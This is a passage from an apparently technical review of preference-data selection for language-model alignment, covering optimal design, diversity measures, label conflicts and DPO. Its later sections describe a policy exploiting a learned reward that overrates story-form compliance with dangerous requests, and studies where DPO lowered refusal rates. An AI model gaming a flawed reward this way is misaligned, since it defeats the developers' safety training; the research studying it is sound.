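All of these theorems assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the same reward function underlies every label. If either assumption fails, the estimate may converge to the wrong value. Suppose annotators answer at random a fifth of the time. They then prefer a response whose reward is three points higher 86% of the time instead of 95%, and the estimated difference approaches 1.8 points instead of three as the developer collects more labels.

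Except for ActiveDPO's, the theorems for language models also assume fixed features that can express the true reward. Liu and colleagues say that their analysis applies most directly to training a linear reward head on a frozen model, and that features that cannot represent people's preferences may introduce systematic bias. The design cannot detect this problem by itself. If the features did not distinguish refusing from complying, z would be zero for both refusal pairs, and the D-optimal design would give them no labels.

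For data pruning, the most important assumption is that labels are fresh and repeatable. Scheid and colleagues' algorithm collects labels for each selected pair in proportion to its share, often many per pair, and treats each label as an independent draw. In the 100-pair example with a budget of 300, each group should get 100 labels, so each refusal pair is labelled 50 times and each tone pair about once.

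A finished dataset usually has one label per pair, so with only two refusal pairs in the pool, pruning cannot make refusals a third of a large subset. The spread-out ten from earlier has the highest determinant of any ten-pair subset, but the best 30-pair subset has 20 tone, 8 code and 2 refusal pairs. The model learns nothing more about refusals from larger subsets, so its error on refusals stops shrinking and the rate d/√T no longer applies.

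Two labels are also too few for a useful estimate. If both favor the refusal, the maximum-likelihood weight is infinite, and if they disagree, the weight is zero. Copying the two pairs or weighting them more heavily would raise the computed determinant without adding information, because the labels would be the same.

A developer who is still collecting data can also have different annotators judge the same pair, or write new dangerous requests whose responses differ in the same features. But Scheid and colleagues prove that if candidates arrive one prompt at a time and the selector cannot go back, on some sequences every algorithm's regret stays above a positive constant.

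### Labels spent on preferences that are already clear

Zhao and Jun question the D-optimal and G-optimal criteria, which reduce uncertainty about the size of the reward gaps. A developer may only need to know which response is better, meaning the sign of θ·z. Suppose the confidence interval for one pair's gap runs from 2 to 6, and another's runs from −0.3 to 0.5. A G-optimal method labels the first pair because its interval is wider, even though the sign of that pair's gap is already known and the sign of the second pair's is not.

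Their greedy method uses the position of the interval as well as its width. For every pair, it computes

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|.

This is how much the interval must shrink to exclude zero. The method labels the pair with the largest value, updates the estimate and repeats. In the example, the values are 2 − 4 = −2 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it labels the second pair.

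Their Theorem 5 shows how many labels this can save. There are d pairs, each with its own feature. One pair has a small true gap ε, and the others have a true gap of 1. Determining the sign of a gap takes a number of labels proportional to 1 divided by the gap squared, because the error has to shrink below the gap. A rule that always labels the pair with the widest interval distributes the labels almost evenly, so by the time it determines the sign for the hardest pair, every pair has about 1/ε² labels, or about d/ε² in total. The greedy method stops labelling the easy pairs once their signs are clear and needs about d + 1/ε² labels. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

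The greedy method saves labels only if the goal is to learn which response in each pair is better, not by how much. With a gap of 0.1, annotators prefer the better response 52.5% of the time, and choosing the wrong one loses a tenth of a point. The 10,000 labels determine all 100 gaps to within about 0.1, while the greedy method's 200 labels determine most of them only to within about one point, ignoring constants. Reinforcement learning responds to the size of the reward, so the extra precision may be useful. The theory also excludes exact ties. If two responses were equally good, the greedy method would eventually send all further labels to that pair.

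For the 100 pairs, suppose the true gap is 0.5 for tone, 1 for code and 3 for refusals. Zhao and Jun's design minimizes the largest ratio of standard error to gap, which gives tone 69% of the labels, code 21% and refusals 10%. The D-optimal design still gives each group a third. With a gap of 3, two labels will both favor the refusal 91% of the time, so two labels are often enough to determine the sign of the gap but not to estimate its size.

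Zhao and Jun describe the earlier guarantees as worst-case results that ignore how hard a particular problem is. Their main point holds for Mukherjee and colleagues' ranking bound, because the D-optimal design behind it does not use the gaps to decide where to collect labels. But the description is a little too strong, since the bound itself does depend on the gaps.

They also give an algorithm that approximates their design in rounds, dropping each pair once the sign of its reward gap is clear. Ignoring logarithms and absolute constants, the leading term in its label count is within a factor of 2.8 of a lower bound for all methods with the same success guarantee, provided no gap exceeds three points. The factor grows to about 2,750 for gaps of up to ten points.

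The label count also includes an initial phase that grows with d². For the 15-feature problem in the paper's simulation, the formula requires more than three million labels before the main algorithm starts, whereas the practical version used 75. The proof also requires the algorithm to collect a second, fresh label for every label from its main rounds, because its confidence intervals are valid only for labels whose selection did not depend on earlier answers. The practical version skips this step and reuses all its labels.

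### Tests of the sign-based methods

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy method on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless responses, training a linear reward head on a frozen two-billion-parameter language model. They compared it with five alternatives, including random selection, D-optimal design and uncertainty sampling, which labels the pairs with the smallest estimated gap. Over 50 runs with batches of 50 labels, the greedy method predicted held-out preferences most accurately. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to the greedy method. This pattern fits their argument, because the width of the interval matters most when the reward is still largely unknown.

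They say D-optimal design slows down because it does not use the labels it collects. But their formula for it includes the current estimate of θ, which comes from those labels, so the explanation is not entirely convincing.

A second test measured whether the learned rewards helped select better responses. For each of 1,000 new prompts, another language model wrote eight responses, the trained reward head picked one, and two larger reward models scored the choice. The greedy method had the highest average score from both larger models at all three label budgets. Its improvement over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals for the improvements included zero.

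The third test used simulated preferences so that the algorithm could request labels for the same pair repeatedly. The pool had 60 pairs with large gaps and 40 with small ones. Zhao and Jun counted how many pairs had an estimated gap larger than its estimated uncertainty after about 10,000 and 20,000 labels. The practical version of their round-based algorithm had more such pairs than all five alternatives at both points. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it concentrated on the 40 small-gap pairs, whose features vary in few directions, and learned little about the others. Even the smaller total averages about 100 labels per pair, more than any ordinary preference dataset provides.

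None of the three tests involved training a language model on the learned reward. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model aligned using it, and suggest looking for a design criterion that targets the aligned model directly.

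## Whether distance between preference pairs measures what they teach

All the guarantees so far take the similarity between items as given, and the 100-pair example derives it from known groups. A real pool comes without known groups, so a developer has to compute similarity from the text or from the model. Selecting pairs that cover the pool, or that spread out across it, then helps training only if nearby pairs teach similar things.

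### What counts as a duplicate

The simplest way to measure the distance between two preference pairs is to compare embeddings of their prompts, which are vectors produced by a language model. Suppose two pairs have the same angry email as their prompt. One contrasts a courteous reply with a curt one, and the other contrasts a correct refund amount with a wrong one. Their prompt embeddings are identical, so a diversity-based method treats them as duplicates.

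A developer can tell responses apart by embedding them. *AMPO* (2025), which chooses among many responses to the same prompt, uses their embeddings to avoid picking several that are close together. To represent a preference pair, a developer can average the two response embeddings or join them into one longer vector with the chosen response first.

A third option is to subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. This difference vector is the z of the linear reward model, with embeddings as the features. A pair with a courteous and a curt answer about a recipe then counts as a duplicate of the pair with a courteous and a curt reply to the email. This is right for a linear reward, but a language model can learn to behave differently with different prompts. Suppose one pair prefers a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent, and another prefers an explanation of how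 to make soup over a refusal. If the embeddings mostly reflect the wording of the responses, the two pairs have nearly opposite difference vectors and look contradictory, although the model needs both.

Comparing training gradients comes closest to showing whether two preference pairs teach the same thing, because pairs are duplicates if they would change the model's parameters in the same way. But each pair's gradient requires a backward pass through the model and changes as the model learns.

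| Representation | Pairs it treats as duplicates | Effect of exchanging chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt embedding | Similar prompts, whatever the responses | None |
| Average of the response embeddings | Similar responses overall | None |
| Response embeddings joined in order | Similar chosen responses and similar rejected ones | Small if the two responses are similar |
| Difference vector | The same contrast between responses, even for unrelated prompts | Sign reverses |
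| Training gradient | The same change to the model | Direction reverses, and length may change |

### Exchanging chosen and rejected

The last column of the table reports a simple test. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses what the pair teaches, so a good representation of the pair should change too.

If someone reverses the labels of both refusal pairs in the pool of 100, every distance based on prompt embeddings or averaged responses stays the same. The algorithms select the same ten pairs with the same scores, and the 63% guarantee still holds. But any refusal pairs in the subset now train the model to help with nerve agents.

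Gradients distinguish a preference pair from the same pair with its chosen and rejected responses swapped. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) write the gradient of a pair's loss as −(1 − p)∇m, where m is the chosen response's lead in implicit reward, p = σ(m), and 1 − p is the pair's DPO weight. Swapping the responses changes the gradient to p∇m, which points the opposite way. The two gradients have equal length at the start of training, but once m reaches 3, the swapped pair would move the model about 20 times as far as the original.

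Difference vectors also pass this test, but some scores ignore their sign, which records which response was preferred. If similarity is an inner product, reversing one difference vector flips the signs of the off-diagonal entries in its row and column of the similarity matrix, which leaves the determinant and eigenvalues unchanged. A developer could therefore reverse half the labels in a pool without changing any log-determinant or D-optimal score. Similarities that depend on distance keep the sign, but *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) removes it by first squaring the coordinates of its difference vectors. Ignoring the sign makes sense when choosing which pairs to label, but doing so when selecting from a labelled dataset means ignoring the labels.

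### Near-identical responses

The k-center bound assumes that nearby items have similar labels and losses. A hard case for this assumption is a pair of responses that differ by one word, such as "I can give you those instructions" and "I can't give you those instructions."

Embedding models tend to place a sentence and its negation close together. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth placed both equally close. One model gave a cosine similarity of 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase.

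Cao then repeated the comparison on a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the first sentence's embedding was closer to that of its own negation than to that of the second sentence 52% of the time. Even for pairs rated above 0.8, this happened about 23% of the time. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also describes high similarity between sentences like "I go to school" and "I do not go to school."

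Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are 0.32 apart. Suppose the two sentences about instructions are responses to a dangerous request, and the model has learned to prefer the refusal by five points. Its loss is 0.007 if the refusal is the chosen response and 5.007 if it is the rejected one. With the embeddings joined in order, these two versions of the pair are only 0.45 apart, so any limit on how fast the loss changes must be at least 11 per unit of distance. With prompt embeddings, the distance is zero, so no finite limit holds.

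Most real pairs of a complying response and a refusal are easier to separate, because only the complying response contains a page of instructions. Pairs are more likely to be hard to separate when one detail decides which response is better, such as a wrong dose or a missing minus sign in code.

Difference vectors may handle negation better than ordinary similarity. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts, using the text encoder of a model that matches images with text. The difference was 31% as long as a typical embedding, and its direction was fairly consistent, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 between concepts. The embeddings therefore encode negation, even though it barely affects their overall similarity. However, a short difference vector has little weight in a determinant unless the developer rescales it. A tone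 pair whose responses have a cosine similarity of 0.7 has a squared length of 0.6, six times that of the pair with the single changed word. Rescaling all vectors to the same length would fix this but also magnify meaningless differences between nearly identical responses.

### Usefulness changes during training

Even a perfect measure of what a pair teaches would not show whether the model has already learned it. Suppose the model learns the tone pairs first and reaches a lead of three points on each before learning anything about code or refusals. The 90 tone pairs then have 46% of the total weight, the 8 code pairs 43% and the 2 refusal pairs 11%. A subset with the pool's proportions suited the start of DPO, when all pairs had equal weight, but no longer suits the weights at this stage.

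Wu and colleagues measured this change while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 4,134 pairs of mathematical solutions, one correct and one incorrect. They scored every pair after 50, 150 and 250 training steps. The score is the squared gradient divided by the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes:

(1 − p)² / [p(1 − p)] = e⁻ᵐ.

The small constant added to the denominator does not change the ranking. The rank correlation between early and late checkpoints was below 0.5. With batches of 16 pairs, 250 steps is about one pass through the data, so the ranking can change substantially before a model has trained on every pair twice.

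They interpret a high score as a "stable confident error," meaning a strong correction in a region where the loss behaves smoothly. But the simplified formula shows that the score ranks pairs only by how strongly the model prefers the rejected response, which is the same order the DPO loss would give. So the only thing that changed between checkpoints was which pairs the model got most wrong.

Their selection method, SAGE, takes a new batch of candidates every 25 steps, scores them with the current model and trains on the highest-scoring part. It scores each response separately with the same formula and divides by length, so its ranking can differ from a ranking by the loss. Over five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SAGE averaged 37.3% on eight sets of mathematics problems, compared with 36.1% for the full dataset and 35.3% for a random subset of the same size. In single runs with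 a seven-billion-parameter model, SAGE averaged 59.0%, the full dataset 56.6% and the random subset 54.0%.

These results support selecting during training, but they don't show how much a fixed subset loses by becoming outdated, because no baseline applies SAGE's score just once, before training. Refreshing the candidates more or less often than every 25 steps lowered accuracy only slightly.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that models learned preference pairs in a very similar order from run to run. They recorded when models began to rank each of 300 held-out pairs correctly and kept doing so, across 40 runs with four models and different training subsets. This stable order is compatible with the changing scores, because a pair that every model learns early is useful early and nearly useless later. A developer might therefore be able to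 plan the order of training in advance, but one fixed subset cannot suit every stage.

### Why spread-out selection collects labelling errors

A representation that passes the swap test creates a new problem by making wrong labels look diverse. Suppose annotators reversed 9 of the 90 tone labels. With difference vectors, the reversed pairs point away from the other tone pairs and form their own group, so the pool now has groups of 81, 9, 8 and 2.

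The greedy facility-location algorithm first picks a correct tone pair, then a reversed one, then a code pair. With a budget of three, it therefore includes a labelling error (the reversed pair) and leaves out refusals. A spread-out set of ten contains two or three reversed tone pairs and two or three correct ones, so their effects largely cancel. A random set of ten would contain about eight correct tone pairs and one reversed pair.

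Prompt embeddings avoid this problem because reversing a pair's label does not change them, so selection does not favor the errors. But they are still a poor measure of how pairs differ in what they teach. A developer who wants to use difference vectors to select spread-out pairs first needs a way to find bad labels.

Unusual text causes similar trouble even when the labels are correct. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, noticed that short examples were often low quality and tended to be outliers in the embedding space. They removed everything shorter than 256 tokens before testing any diversity measure.

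### Removing pairs that conflict

Two methods improve preference training by removing suspicious pairs instead of seeking variety. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from data in which annotators judged each pair on one aspect, such as helpfulness or truthfulness. They found explicit conflicts between aspect and overall preferences in nearly 30% of samples from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

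Their method trains a small reward model for each aspect and uses it to judge the pairs that annotators labelled on other aspects. It rescales each reward gap to between −1 and 1. A pair's preference divergence is minus the sum of these gaps over the other aspects. If the chosen response leads by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on three other aspects, the divergence is −1.9. If it trails by 0.9 and 0.7 on two of them and leads by 0.2 on the third, the divergence is +1.4. The method keeps the pairs with the most negative divergence and trains on them with ordinary DPO. Reversing a label reverses the sign of the divergence, so this score passes the swap test.

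The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback. The win rate is against a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions and uses a language model as judge. The length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long responses.

| Training data | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.1% | 14.0% |
| All pairs | 15.2% | 21.1% |
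| Random 30% | 14.7% | 19.6% |
| 30% with the best agreement under one reward model | 19.6% | 23.3% |
| 30% with the most negative divergence | 21.0% | 26.1% |

Selection and training together took 18.6 GPU hours, compared with 33.6 for training on all pairs. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of conflicting pairs to 30%, the win rate from training on all pairs fell to 13.4%, but their method still reached 20.4%. Training on only the pairs with the highest divergence made the model worse.

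A filter that uses a single reward model accounts for about three quarters of the gain in win rate over the full dataset and a little under half of the length-controlled gain, so much of the improvement does not depend on comparing several aspects. The paper's theorem also guarantees less than the results suggest, because it shows that the selection rule minimizes an upper and a lower bound on a multi-aspect version of the DPO loss, not the loss itself.

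### Removing the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues remove pairs that are hard to learn. They randomly split the dataset in half three times and train a model on each half. They then compute each model's DPO loss on the half it was not trained on, and a pair's average loss measures its difficulty. Their method, Selective DPO, trains on only the easiest pairs, in order of increasing difficulty.

Trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B won 28.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama-3-8B won 25.3%. Ordinary DPO on the full dataset gave 12.5% and 15.5%, although these baseline figures came from an earlier paper. In Gao and colleagues' own runs with four models, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 points on average. Part of the gain may come from longer responses, which they acknowledge Selective DPO tends to favour. Controlling for length reduced Llama's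 gain from 9.8 points to 6.7.

They argue that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity and are not necessarily mislabelled. In one test, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, and performance still dropped, so it can't be that nearly all those labels were wrong. But if a quarter of them were wrong, reversing them all would have corrected one label for every three it made wrong, so the test doesn't show that labelling errors are harmless. Two other results are better evidence for their view. Correcting only the labels that disagreed with a separate reward model's preferences raised win rates by less than a point. The best share of the data to keep also rose from 64% for a model with three billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion, although the labels were the same.

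Errors do seem common at the very end of the ranking. Gao and colleagues judged two of the three hardest examples in a smaller dataset to be mislabelled. In one, the task is to add punctuation, and the rejected response does just that, while the chosen response adds a long description of the Alaskan coast.

Difficult pairs also involve skills that a developer may want. Pairs near the point where performance started to decline often involved arithmetic or translation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO, partly because some correct answers were in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised its score to 28.6%. The other three models also scored lower with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points.

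Selective DPO discards the kind of pair that SAGE prefers. Qi and colleagues' method also favours such pairs, because it keeps those with a small or negative gap in implicit reward. The methods may disagree because their labels differ in reliability. In the mathematics data, the chosen solution has the right final answer, so a model that strongly prefers the other solution is probably wrong. In general conversation data, a strong preference for the rejected response may instead reflect an annotator's mistake.

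### Noise or a real difference in values

Removing conflicting pairs is clearly right if the conflicts are mistakes. Zhang and colleagues assume that one true overall reward exists, and they attribute conflicts mainly to poor data quality rather than to real trade-offs between aspects.

Labels can also conflict because people want different things. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses a language model to infer what level of background knowledge would lead someone to prefer the chosen response. A beginner may prefer a simple explanation and an expert a technical one, in which case both labels are correct. If 70 beginners and 30 experts judge the same two explanations this way, the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of the simple one. If a filter then removes the experts' 30 labels because they conflict with the majority,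 the data no longer records their preference. The remaining labels are unanimous, so the estimated gap grows without limit.

Aspects can also conflict for good reasons. Suppose annotators judged a refusal pair on safety, and the other aspects are helpfulness and instruction-following. Reward models for those two aspects could easily score the complying response higher, which would give the pair a positive divergence. The filter would then remove the pairs that teach the model to refuse. Zhang and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that aspects are compatible, but a developer who combines helpfulness and safety data cannot make that assumption.

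Their experiments cannot settle the dispute, because their judge model applies one standard to every response and so cannot measure the loss of a minority's preferences. Repeated labels from each of several people would help. The conflict is probably noise if the same person gives different answers on different days, but probably not if each person is consistent and they disagree with each other. This can't be checked in a dataset with one label per pair.

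### Better representations

Defenders of diversity-based selection can reply that these problems are specific to certain measures of similarity, and that better measures would fix them. The best evidence on this question comes from instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each from a pool of about 396,000, using several selection methods and varying amounts of duplication. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each dataset and compared 11 existing diversity measures with the models' scores on two tests of general ability. They repeated the comparison with Qwen-2.5-7B on 25 datasets. The table gives the average of two kinds of correlation.

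| Diversity measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Log-determinant | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Distance to the nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Evenness across clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Yang and colleagues' own measure, NovelSum, adds up the distances between selected examples, giving more weight to close neighbours and increasing distances in crowded parts of the pool. It increases those distances because mathematics and code examples may have similar embeddings but contain different information. Yang and colleagues designed NovelSum after studying the LLaMA results, so the Qwen correlation of 0.90 is the more independent test. Selecting data greedily with a version of NovelSum also produced better models than random selection or facility location.

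The embedding model matters too. NovelSum's correlation on Qwen was 0.90 with Qwen's own embeddings but 0.64 with embeddings from BERT, an older and smaller model. So a measure that works well with one pairing of embedding model and trained model may fail with another, as facility location did.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, compared embeddings with gradients as measures of diversity. They created about 300 training sets for mathematics and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, then tested the resulting models on unfamiliar problems. For mathematics, gradient diversity had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance, and embedding diversity had one of 0.75. For the sentence task, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.84.

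A further experiment by Jung and colleagues suggests why. They generated one collection of problems with many kinds of reasoning but few topics, and another with many topics but few kinds of reasoning. With 10,000 examples from each, the first gave a performance score of 54.8 and the second 38.2. The gradient measure correctly rated the first as more diverse, while the embedding measure rated the second as more diverse. The gradients came from a fixed model with only half a billion parameters, so measuring diversity may not require constantly updating the model, even though the usefulness of individual pairs changes.

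This evidence makes the defence plausible, but it comes from instruction data, which have no chosen and rejected responses to swap. Jung and colleagues compute diversity from the eigenvalues of a matrix of inner products between gradients. With the same measure applied to DPO gradients, reversing half the labels would not change the diversity score.

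## Whether a low preference loss implies the wanted behaviour

Suppose a developer has solved the problem of measuring similarity and found a weighted subset whose preference loss equals the pool's at every parameter setting. The three weighted pairs from the 100-pair example do this, and no coreset can do better. To conclude that a model trained on this subset will behave well, the developer needs six premises.

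1. Training on the subset reaches a low loss, which is then also a low loss on the pool.
2. A low loss means that the learned reward is close to the true one or, with DPO, that the model has become more likely to give the chosen responses.
3. A policy trained on a nearly correct reward gives good responses.
4. A model that does well on average also does well on the rare prompts that matter most.
5. What the model learns from the pool's prompts carries over to other prompts in the intended way.
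6. The labels express the behaviour that the developer wants.

A developer can check the first premise by measuring the loss. Every other premise can fail while the loss is low.

### A reward that is accurate on average

Classical RLHF trains the policy to maximize the score from a learned reward model. If the reward model overrates a few rare responses, training tends to find them.

In this example, a model can respond to a dangerous request by refusing, complying plainly, or complying in the form of a story. The true reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying in either form. The reward model scores refusals and plain compliance correctly, but it gives a reward of 2 to compliance written as a story, which makes up one in a thousand responses in the data. The last two columns of the table show how often the best policy under the RLHF objective gives each response, for two values of β, the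 strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point.

| Response | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 1 | 1 | 95.8% | 3.9% |
| Plain compliance | 9.9% | 0 | 0 | 3.9% | almost 0% |
| Compliance as a story | 0.1% | 0 | 2 | 0.3% | 96.1% |

The learned reward has an average error of only 0.002, and its preference loss on pairs drawn from the same data is about 0.0009 above the lowest achievable. Yet with a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the policy's refusal rate falls from 90% to 4%, and without the penalty it would fall to zero.

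The stronger penalty prevents this, but it also limits how much a correct reward can improve behaviour. With β = 1 and no errors, refusals would rise only from 90% to 96%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1.

### When a low error is enough

Let ε be the average absolute error of the learned reward on the data. Suppose neither the best policy nor the trained policy gives any response more than C times as often as it occurs in the data. Then the trained policy's regret, which is the true reward lost by using it instead of the best policy, has a simple upper limit in terms of C and ε.

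1. On the responses of either policy, the average error is at most C·ε, because no response counts more than C times as much as in the data.
2. The trained policy has at least as high a learned reward as the best policy, since it maximizes the learned reward.
3. The learned reward may underrate the best policy by C·ε and overrate the trained one by C·ε, so the regret is at most 2C·ε.

In the example without a penalty, C is 1,000 and the limit on regret is 4, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.00005. The condition on C is a form of density-ratio coverage, which diversity-based selection does not directly target.

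The penalty also limits C. If the data come from the starting model and the rewards span a range R, then C is at most e^(R/β), and the same argument limits the loss in the penalized objective. With R = 2, this bound on C is about 7 for β = 1 but about 485 million for β = 0.1. A small error everywhere, not just on average, would also be enough, because the regret is then at most twice the largest error. Optimal design is meant to give this kind of guarantee, but only for a linear reward and only on the candidate responses.

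*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves more general versions of both halves of this argument. A sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret in the worst case. But for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions on which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. The paper also shows that similar problems remain when the objective includes a penalty like the one in RLHF.

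The theorem's worst case requires only one reward model with a badly placed error, and ordinary training may rarely produce one. Developers can also collect new labels on the trained policy's responses, which would soon reveal the stories. They cannot do this with a fixed pool, and a subset of the pool can only contain fewer examples of the problem.

### A falling loss and a less likely chosen response

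DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but a low loss still doesn't guarantee the wanted behaviour. The loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both responses become less likely.

Suppose β is 0.1 and both responses start with a log-probability of −50. Training lowers the chosen response to −60 and the rejected one to −100. Their implicit rewards are then −1 and −5, and this difference of 4 reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.02. But the model is about 22,000 times less likely to give the chosen response than before. The lost probability has gone to other responses, and the loss for this pair does not depend on what they are.

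*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, they trained a model with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement. Each response was one token, the unit of text that a language model produces at each step. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

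Their theory explains how a preference between two negative answers can favour a positive one. The model has an output vector for each token. In this one-token setting, training raises the log-probability of any third token in proportion to the inner product of its vector with the difference

(vector of the chosen token) − (vector of the rejected token),

apart from an amount that is the same for all third tokens. If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of the meaning they share. Take made-up vectors (1, 0.2) for "No" and (1, −0.2) for "Never", where the first coordinate stands for disagreement. The difference is (0, 0.4), so disagreement no longer matters. A "Yes" at (−1, 0.5) gets a push of 0.2, while a lower-case "no" at (1, 0.2) gets only 0.08.

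For longer responses, displacement also depends on the model's internal states. Razin and colleagues derive a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity), and a higher score predicts more displacement. To compute it, they sum the model's hidden embeddings over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum.

The derivation assumes that training can move each hidden embedding freely, which is not true of a real network, but its predictions still held. On UltraFeedback, models were trained on groups of 512 pairs taken from five points in the CHES ranking, and the groups with higher scores always had a larger fall in the chosen responses' log-probability. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the inner product of their last hidden embeddings predicted the fall. A developer who uses an ordinary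 measure of text similarity to look for the pairs that cause it may therefore miss them.

### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement can undo safety training. They used two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. They trained each model with DPO on 85% of its own pairs.

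The loss fell, and the refusal rate on the training prompts also fell, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop in refusals.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, which resembles the choice between "No" and "Never". Training only on pairs in which both responses complied also lowered refusals, so pairs of two refusals were not the only cause.

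Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more brought the drop back. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response also prevented the drop, but filtering the data increased refusals more. DPO on a separate set of responses, written by various models and labelled by people, did not cause the drop.

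This experiment is a problem for coresets, because a subset that reproduced the full pool's loss would also have reproduced the fall in refusals. The 5% subset that worked did so because training on it differed from training on the full pool. The experiment is also a problem for diversity-based selection, which compares pairs with each other, whereas displacement depends on how similar the two responses within a pair are. A hundred prompts about different crimes, each with two polite refusals, would look very diverse even though the two responses in each pair are similar.

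Selecting by difference vectors might happen to help, because a pair with two similar responses adds little to a determinant. This needs testing before anyone relies on it, because the simpler similarity measures predicted displacement poorly.

Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement is probably harmless in many ordinary settings. It matters a great deal for the refusal pairs, but hardly at all for the tone pairs if one courteous reply loses probability to another.

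### Rankings that training left unchanged

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had already shown, in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, that a falling loss need not mean that the model prefers the chosen response. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO scored below 60% on common preference datasets, where guessing gives 50% if each prompt has two responses.

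The cause lies in the reference model. DPO rewards a change relative to the reference, but the model's responses depend on its actual probabilities. If the reference gives the rejected response a log-probability that is higher by c, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once its loss is at or below

−log σ(βc).

With β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.69 for c = 0, 0.31 for c = 10 and 0.007 for c = 50. Gaps of that size are possible because the log-probability of a response is a sum over all its tokens, so a long response usually has a much lower log-probability than a short one. At c = 50, if training makes the chosen response's implicit reward two points higher than the rejected response's, the loss falls to 0.13, but the rejected response is still about ten trillion times as likely as the chosen one.

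Chen and colleagues tracked rankings while training three models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. In the run they describe in detail, which used Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when the validation loss was lowest. Most of the drop in loss came from widening the margin on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

They also compared ranking accuracy with the win rate. The two rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and the loss on held-out pairs were still improving. This is better evidence on whether a low loss implies good behaviour than the low ranking accuracy is, because a developer would normally use the loss on held-out pairs to detect overfitting.

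A low ranking accuracy is not always a fault, because a model can give a higher probability to a short, poor answer than to one particular long, good answer and still write other good answers most of the time. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

Razin and colleagues later showed where the probability goes when the chosen response loses it, and that the outcome can be harmful even with one prompt and one-token responses. Chen and colleagues had noticed that the pairs whose rankings were hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones, and that the easy ones tended to have less ambiguous labels. Gao and colleagues found in 2025 that difficult pairs lowered the win rate, which suggests that trying harder to fit the remaining pairs is not the remedy.

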